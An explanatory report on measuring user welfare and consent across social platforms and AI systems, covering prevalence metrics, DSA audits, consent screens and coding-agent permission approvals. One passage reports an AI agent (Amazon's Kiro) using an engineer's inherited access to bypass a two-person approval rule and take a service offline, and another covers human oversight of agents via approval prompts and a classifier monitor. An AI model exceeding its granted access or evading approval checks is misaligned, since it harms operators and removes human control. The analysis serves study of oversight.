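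Potentially harmful exchanges became more common in the rated conversations during the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Better models might have contributed by making fewer ordinary mistakes, which would leave fewer complaints among the ratings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings concern potentially harmful exchanges and 300 are complaints about wrong answers. If the complaints disappear, the potentially harmful share rises from 5% to about 7% with no additional cases.

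Anthropic says the vast majority of Claude's use is helpful. It says its safeguards mostly check single exchanges and so may miss patterns that develop over time. It recommends studying individual users across conversations. It also thinks reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because users often ask Claude to decide for them. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot examine the conversations, but the team published its grading prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis.

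### What Meta counted and what it asked

Unlike the GPT-4o ratings, Meta's safety figures for Instagram have had an outside check. The company regularly publishes the prevalence of rule-breaking content, an estimate of the share of content views that go to posts breaking a given rule. It estimated that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. The accounting firm EY assessed the next quarter's report, and in May 2022 Meta announced that EY had found the metrics fairly stated and the company's internal controls effective.

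Meta had also run an internal survey in 2021 that asked Instagram users about harmful experiences in the past seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described the survey to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. In it, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances. A lawsuit that 33 states filed against Meta in October 2023 cites the same survey, in which about 28% of users said they had witnessed bullying. The states allege that Meta misled the public by publishing the low prevalence figures while keeping the survey private.

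A figure of 0.05% can be accurate alongside one of 28%, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day, and each has a 0.055% chance of being a bullying post. Over a week, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00055)^700 ≈ 32%

If every user is like this, about a third of them see bullying each week, although only one view in 1,800 is of a bullying post. The true figures depend on how much people scroll and how the posts are distributed. If the same number of bullying posts went only to 5% of users, each of them would see nearly eight a week and everyone else would see none, but prevalence would be the same.

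The survey also covered experiences that Meta's figures could miss. Users decided what counted as bullying, so they could include remarks that break no rule. An unwanted advance may arrive in a private message instead of a post. Prevalence also gives a crude insult and a frightening threat the same weight, and auditing the calculation does not change that.

Prevalence can even improve because people scroll more. If everyone sees twice as many posts and all the extra ones are harmless, prevalence halves, although users encounter as much bullying as before. If the extra posts include bullying at the same rate as the rest, prevalence stays the same and users see twice as much of it. To assess harm to users, an operator would need at least the number of harmful posts each person sees, as well as prevalence.

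The survey also has weaknesses. People may misremember when something happened, and those with bad experiences may be more willing to answer. A user who saw one rude comment and one who received daily threats can give the same answer. In response to Béjar's testimony, Meta said that surveys of users' perceptions were one part of its safety work and had led to features such as warnings on hurtful comments. This is a reasonable defence of running both measurements, but not of publishing only one.

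Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok makes a related allegation about moderation figures. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the state quotes an internal communication calling the company's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because they leave out the content that moderators miss. With such metrics, a platform could report that it quickly handles nearly everything it finds while missing a great deal. Meta's method avoids this fault if it samples from all views, not just from posts that someone has reported.

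### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

The better-known part of the Kentucky case concerns a tool meant to reduce use. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18. Users who reach the limit see a prompt, but they can easily get past it or turn the feature off. Kentucky was one of more than a dozen states that sued TikTok in the same week of October 2024. It accidentally released passages of its complaint that it had meant to keep secret, and journalists read them before a judge sealed the complaint.

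According to the complaint, TikTok tested the prompts in an experiment and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports the state's claim that TikTok judged the tool's success by three measures, the first being whether media coverage made the public trust the platform more, and that time spent was not one of them. Kentucky also alleges that an executive approved the tool only on condition that it had minimal effect on the company's core metrics, and that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

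If this is right, no version of the tool could have done what its name suggests. A 10% fall would have left average use at about 98 minutes, and reaching 60 would have taken a fall of about 45%. The usual check that no other metric has dropped too far protected the metric the tool was supposed to reduce.

OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports the state's claim that TikTok did not revisit the issue after the test. TikTok answered that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. It added that it had introduced screen-time limits voluntarily. The documents may well look different in full. For example, a company might reasonably want to know whether a new tool would change its revenue before launching it, even if it also hoped the tool would help.

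The prompt may have helped some teenagers even though use fell by an average of only 1.5 minutes. A few may have cut down a lot. Others may have thought about the prompt and decided to keep using the app, which would be a benefit if welfare means satisfying considered preferences. TikTok could have tested this by asking them the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed. Its first measure of success was allegedly the company's reputation, which could improve whether or not the prompt helped anyone.

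Other states' complaints also rely on internal documents. The Nebraska Attorney General published excerpts from its case in which TikTok documents state that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that young users have little ability to regulate themselves. If genuine and fairly quoted, these passages are evidence of what some employees believed, but they do not measure how many users were harmed, and a court has to weigh them against the rest of the record.

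### What auditors test under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay an independent organisation each year to check whether they meet their obligations under the Act. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Meta chose EY to assess its report. The platforms published the first reports in late 2024.

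An auditor can easily check some of these obligations, for example by reading a platform's terms of service or testing whether users can find the option for a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The duties closest to user welfare are harder to check. A platform must assess the serious risks that its design poses, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Auditors have to examine how the platform identified the risks and whether the measures work.

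The Act doesn't specify how effective a measure has to be, so someone has to choose a benchmark. Under the EU's audit rules, platforms should give auditors any benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. Even a careful auditor who adopts these is applying a standard that the platform wrote. Auditors can set a stricter benchmark instead, but they may face the objection that the law doesn't contain it, and different auditors may choose different benchmarks, which makes platforms hard to compare. Official benchmarks would help with both problems, but they would also give platforms a published target to aim at, with the risks that Goodhart described.

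The choice can decide the result. Consider an audit of a screen-time prompt like TikTok's, using the figures that Kentucky alleges:

| Possible benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Every account under 18 has the prompt by default | Probably met |
| The prompt reduces average use by a detectable amount | Met, if 1.5 minutes is more than chance |
| The prompt brings average use down to 60 minutes | Not met |
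| Teenagers sleep better or feel better | Unknown |

The first benchmark is the easiest to verify, and only the last is about welfare. An auditor could truthfully call the prompt effective by the second benchmark even if it changed very little, because a large enough experiment can detect a very small change.

Addictive design is particularly hard to audit because people disagree about what it is. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that the term has no precise definition. She proposes treating it as a property of the whole service, which arises when continuous scrolling, notifications, personal data and ranking work together to keep people using it. If she is right, an auditor who inspects each feature separately could approve all of them and miss the problem. Testing the whole service would require an experiment in which some users get a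 version without that combination.

### Findings on addictive design

The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

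Computer Weekly's *European Commission* also reports the Commission's view that TikTok's existing screen-time and parental tools "do not seem to effectively reduce the risks", because users can easily dismiss or overlook them. Kentucky alleges something similar in its lawsuit, but the Commission is a regulator giving a provisional conclusion after an investigation. The similarity lends the criticism some support, though neither is a final ruling.

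The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

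On 10 July 2026 the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. Its main charge, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), is again that Meta did not adequately assess the risks to users' well-being. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) lists the changes the Commission wants, including turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". The article also calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

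The recommender demand would be hard to audit. A platform could cut the weight on replies by a tenth and truthfully say its feed was less engagement-oriented than before. The Commission would have to specify an earlier version for comparison and a measure of how much the feed still depends on predicted engagement. It would also have to decide whether a change counts if users still spend just as long on the app.

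The European Commission issued further findings against TikTok on 6 November 2026, this time about the content of its main feed. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that, in the Commission's view, the recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". This complaint is separate from the one about infinite scroll, because a feed that stopped after 30 minutes could still fill that time with posts about self-harm.

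Even a final decision against either company would not settle whether the average user is worse off. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission can find a breach without proving how much harm occurred. The small average effects in the Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials would not clear a platform either, because the Act is also concerned with minors and vulnerable adults, whose experiences can differ greatly from the average. The Commission had already imposed a penalty under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X about £104 million for breaches unrelated to addictive design.

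### Audits that outlive the model

Audits under the Act take place once a year, but an AI model can change several times in that time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit result stays accurate. In September 2025, Facchini had models from four providers decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the business pitch the same. Facchini repeated the test in September and October 2026, for a total of 248,400 requests.

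By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. OpenAI still served it under a dated name that is supposed to refer to a fixed version. The model still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap was about four-fifths of its original size. The prompts were identical to the last character, so a change in wording cannot explain the smaller gap. Providers had retired two of the other models and withdrawn the third from the service that Facchini used. Their successors also favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts.

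The direction of the bias was therefore much more stable than its size. Elite founders received more in all 16 runs of the test. An audit's finding that these models favour elite universities would still have been correct a year later, but its figure for the exact size of the bias would not. The change in size matters for any rule that sets a numerical limit. If the limit were 90% of the original difference, the OpenAI model would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026, although nobody at the investment fund had changed anything.

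Facchini also examined the providers' documents, in which the providers promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, the provider did not keep its promise. By comparison, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

The study has some limitations. In 2025 the program did not record which model answered, so identifying the OpenAI model in that round depends on the saved code. The cause of the OpenAI model's change is also unknown. For three of the providers, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so the effect of replacing the model can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed in that time. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. Investment decisions are also only distantly related to users' well-being, though the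 same problem would affect an audit of sycophancy.

Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models, recording the exact version behind every answer, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. Auditing a class works for a bias that most models share, such as the preference for elite universities. A class audit would not have caught the fault in GPT-4o, which became much worse in one update and lessened when OpenAI restored the earlier version. Catching a fault like this requires testing each new version.

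OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. Auditors could easily run quick automated tests, such as one for flattery, on every update. A three-week trial tracking people's social lives would take up much of the ten weeks once researchers had recruited participants and analysed the results, and a year-long trial would finish several versions too late. For these slower measurements, auditors could keep a group of users on an older version, but only if the provider agreed to keep it running.

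## How people consent to repeated changes in practice, and what the law asks

Unlike auditors, who examine a system on purpose, users mostly encounter its changes while trying to do something else, through a new settings screen, a cookie banner or a permission request. Researchers have recorded what people do at such moments and what companies show them.

### Facebook profiles from 2005 to 2011

Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012), in *Silent Listeners*, followed 5,076 early members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network, most of them undergraduates at the start. In seven snapshots, they recorded which parts of each profile were visible to a member of the network who had no friends there. The table gives the share of profiles that showed five of the twelve fields to this stranger:

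| Field | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdate | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

For four years, Facebook users showed strangers less and less. Facebook then redesigned its privacy settings in December 2009, and in April 2010 it began turning entries such as hometown, education and interests into links to public pages. The screen that introduced these links offered "Link All", "Ask Me Later" and, in smaller type, a way to choose pages individually, but it had no button for refusing.

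The difference between fields is the best evidence that the redesign caused the rise. If students had become more relaxed about strangers, their birthdates should have reappeared along with their schools. Home addresses fit this explanation less well, because they also became more visible for a year, although Facebook's announcement mentioned only a user's current city. The panel also had no comparison group that kept the old screens, and early student users may not resemble other users.

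Many students whose 2010 settings let strangers see where they went to school had spent four years hiding it, so those settings were a poor guide to what they wanted. Most of the fields that reappeared were still more visible in May 2011 than they had been before the redesign, so having more time did not lead people to fully restore their old settings.

Stutzman and colleagues also think that people shared more with their friends over these years, though their evidence is indirect. The number of profile fields more than tripled, and apps began adding information of their own. Facebook and many app developers could also see this information. Users may have felt more in control because they could choose which friends saw a post, even as the amount they disclosed to companies kept growing.

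### Consent screens and the effort of refusing

Websites often change how they ask for consent, and enforcement affects those changes. For *ConsentDiff at Scale*, Guo (2026) archived the privacy policies and consent banners of 2,400 sites every month for nine months. Policies kept changing, especially the clauses on why sites collect data and whom they share it with. After regulators announced enforcement action, the share of sites with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points.

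The audit is less reliable on how fast banners change. Guo's software sorted banners into five designs, and 28% to 41% of them, depending on the original design, appeared to have a different design a month later. But the software's accuracy score was about 0.84. If it were right 84% of the time and its errors were independent from month to month, it would report a change in nearly 30% of banners that had stayed the same. It probably repeats its errors on the same banner, which would make false changes rarer, but the true rate of change could still be well below the reported one.

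Guo also scores how well each banner matches the promises in the site's policy, and finds better matches where users can see a "Reject all" button. This result is partly built into the score, because the button accounts for 40% of it. The audit covers only sites, so it can't show whether users noticed any of the changes.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, measure how much work a banner demands before a user can refuse. A script looks for the first usable alternative to accepting everything and records four quantities, which the researchers combine as

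PSI = αD + βT + γF + δH

D is the distance scrolled in screen heights, T is the time taken in seconds, F is the number of times keyboard navigation loops, and H is the number of relevant controls the script has to uncover. The weights are all 1 unless an auditor chooses others.

For example, a banner with "Reject" beside "Accept" might take one second and score 1. Another might involve 1.5 screens of scrolling, four seconds and two hidden controls, and score 7.5. Adding seconds to screen heights is arbitrary, so Guo and Wei recommend reporting the four parts as well as the total. They also say the index doesn't measure whether people understand what they agree to.

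The index scores each encounter separately. A person who meets one difficult banner a day has a daily total of 7.5, while a person who meets thirty easy ones has a total of 30. A regulator that tracked only the average score could therefore report steady improvement while people spent more and more effort refusing.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, can ask for consent dozens of times an hour. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic's 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

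Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer checking every step in advance and instead intervening when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible response to an agent that had proved reliable. But people who dislike being asked may also be more likely to stay for 750 sessions, and some users may have needed time to find a setting they would have chosen on the first day.

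Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of requests, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. The comparison with plans doesn't establish fatigue either, because people may reject a plan when they would like a different one, whereas a request to run a routine test gives them little to object to.

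### Telling fatigue from justified trust

A better test is whether people catch the rare bad request. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

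The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the low rate, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic's account also doesn't show that chance determined who saw the command late. Testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

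A stronger experiment would use people's own work and randomly vary how many requests they saw before a planted dangerous one. If trust is justified, people should approve safe requests faster as they learn what the agent does, but still catch about as many dangerous ones. Fatigue should make them miss more, and a day's rest should restore some of their attention. Experimenters could also randomly assign people a more or less reliable agent. If both groups came to approve equally often, their approval would not depend on the agent's reliability.

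Interruptions need a similar test, and the useful figure would be the share of harmful actions that users stopped in time. A rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% is encouraging if users stop harmful actions before they take effect, but it means much less if they interrupt after the agent has deleted files.

Anthropic responded by asking users less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have run by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. Anthropic published this result to support its decision, and the figure comes from planted commands rather than ordinary work. Even so, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large. The classifier may well protect people's files better than they do themselves, but it can't replace their consent, because a safe command can still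 take a project in a direction its owner doesn't want.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A user who grants a standing permission consents once, and that consent may stay in force after circumstances change. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, defined broadly to include chatbots. In 44 of them, access or authority granted for one purpose extended into other activities.

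In the clearest example, Microsoft's Copilot continued to return material from more than 20,000 code repositories on GitHub after their owners had made them private, because copies from the earlier period remained available. In another case, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

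These counts don't show how common the problem is, because they depend on what journalists and the public reported. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the collection contains only about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

Wang and colleagues warn that users can start approving requests without scrutiny, so asking again before every action is a poor remedy. Permissions could instead expire after a month or when a project ends. This is a mild form of precommitment, since the user sets the limit before getting used to the access. Expiry dates would not have prevented the Amazon incident, though, because the agent should never have received the engineer's authority in the first place.

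### Harm that no single decision contains

The best-known account of why separate decisions fail is a 2013 *Harvard Law Review* article by the law professor Daniel Solove on what he calls privacy self-management. He argues that too many organisations collect data for anyone to manage each relationship. He also argues that a person may reasonably disclose one harmless fact today and another next year, without being able to foresee what somebody could learn by combining them.

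Stutzman and colleagues cite earlier work in which Acquisti and Gross used hometown and birthdate together, two of the fields in the Facebook panel, to predict Americans' social security numbers with reasonable accuracy. Suppose that showing either fact alone is harmless, but showing both creates a risk of identity theft. Someone who decides about each in isolation will see no risk either time. Paying closer attention to each decision would not help, because the risk comes from showing both facts.

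*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, that the effects of each instance of data collection seem small until they are combined. This also applies to product design, where a user might not mind autoplay or late notifications separately but might lose an hour's sleep when a feed has both.

Solove does not conclude that the state should decide for everyone, because people disagree about how much privacy they want, and forbidding a use of data also overrides those who would have welcomed it. He calls this the consent dilemma. A person could accept his argument and still think users should decide, provided they decide about the combination.

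### Quiet changes in American law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Its staff warned in February 2024 that a company may break the law if it loosens its data practices, for instance by using customers' data to train AI, and tells customers only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning follows earlier cases but is not a binding rule.

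One of those cases concerned the Facebook redesign. As Stutzman and colleagues report, the Commission's 2011 complaint alleged that Facebook's privacy wizard did not adequately disclose that the new settings would override users' existing choices. For example, a list of friends that a user had shown only to friends would become public. The settlement required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings.

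A series of small, openly announced changes is harder to challenge. If the changes deceive no one, the Commission would have to show that they were unfair. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The Commission's 1980 policy statement accepts that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The same reasoning could perhaps extend to the combined harm of twenty updates, since nothing in the test limits a practice to a single act. But the Commission would still need evidence of the total harm, which companies seldom collect.

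### Minor changes in European law

Article 19 of the European Union's Directive 2019/770 governs changes to digital services that a trader supplies over time, including many that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. A trader may make a change that isn't needed to keep the service up to standard only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. The trader must also inform the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra.

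Consumers have stronger rights if a change harms their access to or use of the service in more than a minor way. The trader must then tell them about it reasonably far in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. They may end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the trader lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost.

Suppose each of the invented feed's twenty updates cuts the number of posts from accounts a user follows by 3%. An operator could plausibly call each cut minor, but after all twenty the user sees 46% fewer of these posts, which few people would call minor. The Article refers to "the modification" and contains no instruction to add successive modifications together, so on its plain wording a series like this could well leave users without the stronger rights.

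A court might still assess the twenty updates together. If the operator planned the whole reduction in January, they look like one modification made in instalments. The service must also continue to match its description in the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect, but contracts rarely promise a particular mix of posts. Under the directive's recitals, the seriousness of a change depends partly on what is normal for services of the same type. If the operators of all large feeds make the same cuts, what is normal changes too, leaving no fixed baseline for comparison.

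The test would also miss much of the harm to users' welfare. An update that keeps people scrolling past midnight doesn't obviously impair their access or use, and by the usual metrics they use the service more. The right to leave is also a weak remedy for someone whose friends all stay. Keeping the unmodified service would be more useful, but a trader has to offer that only if it wants to avoid giving people the right to leave.

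Lawmakers could close the gap by having courts compare the current service with the version the consumer first accepted, or with the last version that came with the stronger notice. "Minor" would remain vague, like the benchmarks in Digital Services Act audits, but a company could no longer avoid the stronger notice by dividing a change into pieces.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed new consumer rules, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations on digital fairness. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the proposal is not yet law.

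Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) lists several measures that concern consent: a ban on manipulative "dark patterns", easier cancellation, an end to unwanted automatic renewals, and clear rights for people who use an AI agent to shop. The ban should help with screens like Facebook's, which offered no way to refuse, but it would do less about a series of honest requests that people are too tired to read.

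Cyprus Mail's account of the rules on addictive design emphasises a right to switch off features that encourage excessive or compulsive spending, while Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* emphasises rules on features that maximise engagement, such as autoplay and persistent notifications. A right to switch features off may achieve little if they are on by default. In Meta's internal test of hidden like counts, under 1% of users changed the setting themselves.

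In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, its coherence and whether it can protect consumers effectively. The proposal may also leave Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 unchanged. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the accompanying simplification directive as amending the rules on consumer rights and electronic privacy, which are separate from Directive 2019/770.

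### Advance notice

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that when people rely on an assistant for months, its developers owe them duties like those of a trustee. These include announcing material changes in advance, giving reasons that users can evaluate, and allowing time to adjust or leave. Lange points out that people who keep using a system after an undisclosed change have not agreed to the changed system in the way they agreed to the original. He cites research on an undisclosed update to an AI companion, after which the share of mental-health posts in its user community rose roughly fivefold.

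Advance notice would have helped those users, but it would help less with slow changes. Lange's duty of disclosure applies to material changes, so twenty immaterial ones might never trigger it. With a lower threshold, users would get twenty notices, and small change tolerance suggests that most people would sensibly ignore them. Two of Lange's other proposals handle gradual change better. Developers would monitor whole populations of users for harm that builds up slowly, and they would review revisions against the relationship that users had invested in, which is closer to a fixed baseline.

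More controversially, Lange holds that a developer can wrong users by changing an assistant for their own good. In his example, a developer makes an assistant push back more often, announces the change in advance and expects engagement to fall. Because users chose the earlier assistant, in his view the developer lacks the authority to impose the new one, even if it is better for them. This position protects people from paternalism, but it could also make sycophancy hard to remove from an assistant whose users have grown fond of it. Lange suggests offering a choice of configurations where possible, but the people who most need the franker version may be the least likely to choose it.

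### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose that a group decide on behalf of everyone. A randomly selected panel, representative of the affected population, would hear from the company and others, deliberate, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Panel members would have days to consider a question that a user decides in seconds. They could also consider the combined effect of many practices, which Solove thinks individuals can't do.

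The proposal is conceptual, and Kyi and colleagues leave trials to later research. Much would depend on who sets the agenda. A panel that met to approve the latest update would have the same problem as users, though its members would be better informed, so it would need to compare the current system with a much older one. A random panel of 100 people also has a 37% chance of including nobody from the heaviest 1% of users, who may have the most at stake, so organisers could reserve places for them. People would still need a way to opt out, because a majority's consent doesn't make a change acceptable to someone who would have refused.

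### Periodic consent to the cumulative change

Alternatively, an operator could ask each user once a year about the whole difference between the present service and the one they first accepted. This single notice would be worth the time it takes to read, unlike twenty separate ones. In the invented feed, the operator might tell the user how much average use has risen and that they now see about half as many posts from accounts they follow. The notice would offer the old settings beside the new ones, with neither selected in advance.

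The notice should always include the original version, so that each year's agreement doesn't become the new baseline. An operator that chose what to describe could mention only the improvements, so an independent body could decide what the notice must cover, including measures of users' well-being where the operator has them.

Users also have to be able to refuse a change. Since operators can't keep every old version running, a workable rule might require them to let users reverse changes to the main settings, such as ranking weights and notifications, and to explain any change that can't be undone.

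An operator could test the idea by randomly giving some users a notice for each update and others a single annual notice. Both groups would be told about the same changes, including one that most people reject when they consider it carefully. If the annual notice works, more people in that group should spot the unwanted change and switch it off. Some months later, the operator could ask both groups whether they were still content with their choices.

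## Methods for measuring user welfare directly

An annual notice can tell users how a year of updates affected their well-being only if the operator has measured it. Operators and researchers have at least six ways to do this without inferring welfare from use:

| Method | Typical question | When people answer | Closest account of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-feed survey | Did you like this video? | Seconds after watching | Preference satisfaction, for one item |
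| Mood sampling | How do you feel right now? | At random moments over days or weeks | Felt experience |
| Well-being scale | How often have you felt calm in the past two weeks? | Every few weeks or months | Felt experience or satisfaction with life |
| Payment to give up a service | How much would we have to pay you to leave for a month? | Before a month away that may really happen | Preference satisfaction |
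| Stated preference after reflection | Having thought about it, which version do you want? | After time or information to consider | Satisfaction of considered preferences |
| Hindsight rating | Now that you know how it turned out, was the advice good? | Once the consequences are known | Preference satisfaction, with better information |

None of these methods measures objective goods such as knowledge or friendship. To measure these goods, researchers have to test what people know or record how often they see their friends.

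### From a survey question to a ranking score

Platforms have built in-feed surveys into their products more fully than any other direct method. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), who work at TikTok, describe in *USM* how the platform uses them. After some videos, a card asks users whether they liked what they just watched, with the answers "like", "neither" and "don't like". Another card asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as sexual content, violence or spam.

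The first distortion comes from sampling. TikTok can ask people only about videos its ranking has shown them, so it learns little about the ones it holds back. Heavy users may also count for more. If a card follows one video in every 1,000, someone who watches 500 videos a day gets ten times as many cards as someone who watches 50. The average is then taken over views instead of people, as in Meta's prevalence figures. The sample also leaves out people who have left the app.

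Many users also ignore the card. Suppose 500 cards go to keen users, of whom 20% answer, and 500 to reluctant users, of whom 4% answer. In the first group 10% dislike the video, and in the second 30% do, so the true dislike rate is 20%. But TikTok receives 120 answers, of which 16 are dislikes, a rate of only 13%. To correct this, Yu and colleagues train a model to predict the probability that a user will answer, and they weight each answer by 1 divided by that probability. Each answer from a keen user then counts 5 times and each answer from a reluctant user 25 times, which gives the true rate of 20%. This works only if the people in each group who answered resemble those who didn't. If the reluctant users who most hated the video closed the app without answering, weighting can't recover their opinions.

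TikTok then trains another model on the answers to predict what any user would say about any video. It adds these predictions to the ranking score as weighted terms, alongside the engagement forecasts. A predicted "don't like" can carry a negative weight. Suppose that weight is −4, and video A scores 0.30 on everything else while video B scores 0.34. If the model predicts a 2% chance that the user would dislike A and a 5% chance for B, the totals are 0.22 and 0.14, so A ranks first.

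Yu and colleagues report that after launch, users' reports of videos fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate of "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. Users objected slightly less often, but the experiment did not measure whether their lives improved.

### How a predicted answer becomes a new proxy

Once a predicted answer helps decide what people see, it is a proxy metric under optimisation pressure, like a predicted reply. It may also be inaccurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. When a ranker picks the top few videos from a large pool, it tends to pick those whose predicted answers are too favourable, for the same reason that released updates tend to have inflated estimates. Authors can also learn which videos the model favours.

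An operator can limit this problem by keeping some survey questions out of the ranking and using them only to check the results. If predicted satisfaction keeps rising while answers to the reserved questions don't improve, the ranking is probably favoring items that the model wrongly predicts will satisfy users.

The survey question may also be too narrow to measure welfare. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Facebook asks some viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?" Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. But a video about betting may match a compulsive gambler's interests and still leave the gambler worse off.

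### What other signals add

Besides surveys, the review by Cunningham and colleagues covers quality scores, which paid raters or classifiers give a post regardless of who is viewing it, and user controls such as "see less like this". These signals can reveal losses that don't show up in engagement at first. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its quality scores, including those for clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

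Signals of dislike are rare but useful. At Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company used the small "X" that hides a post to predict dislikes and ranked posts using these predictions, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that several workshop participants had often got quite different answers when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger others. To counter users' tendency to give high ratings, YouTube has offered mostly superlatives as answer options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

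The breadth of the question also matters, and one platform concluded that "a narrow scope works". When Instagram hid like counts in an internal study, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout, and also found no difference in general well-being. If half of them were in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so the change probably had little effect on how people rated their well-being.

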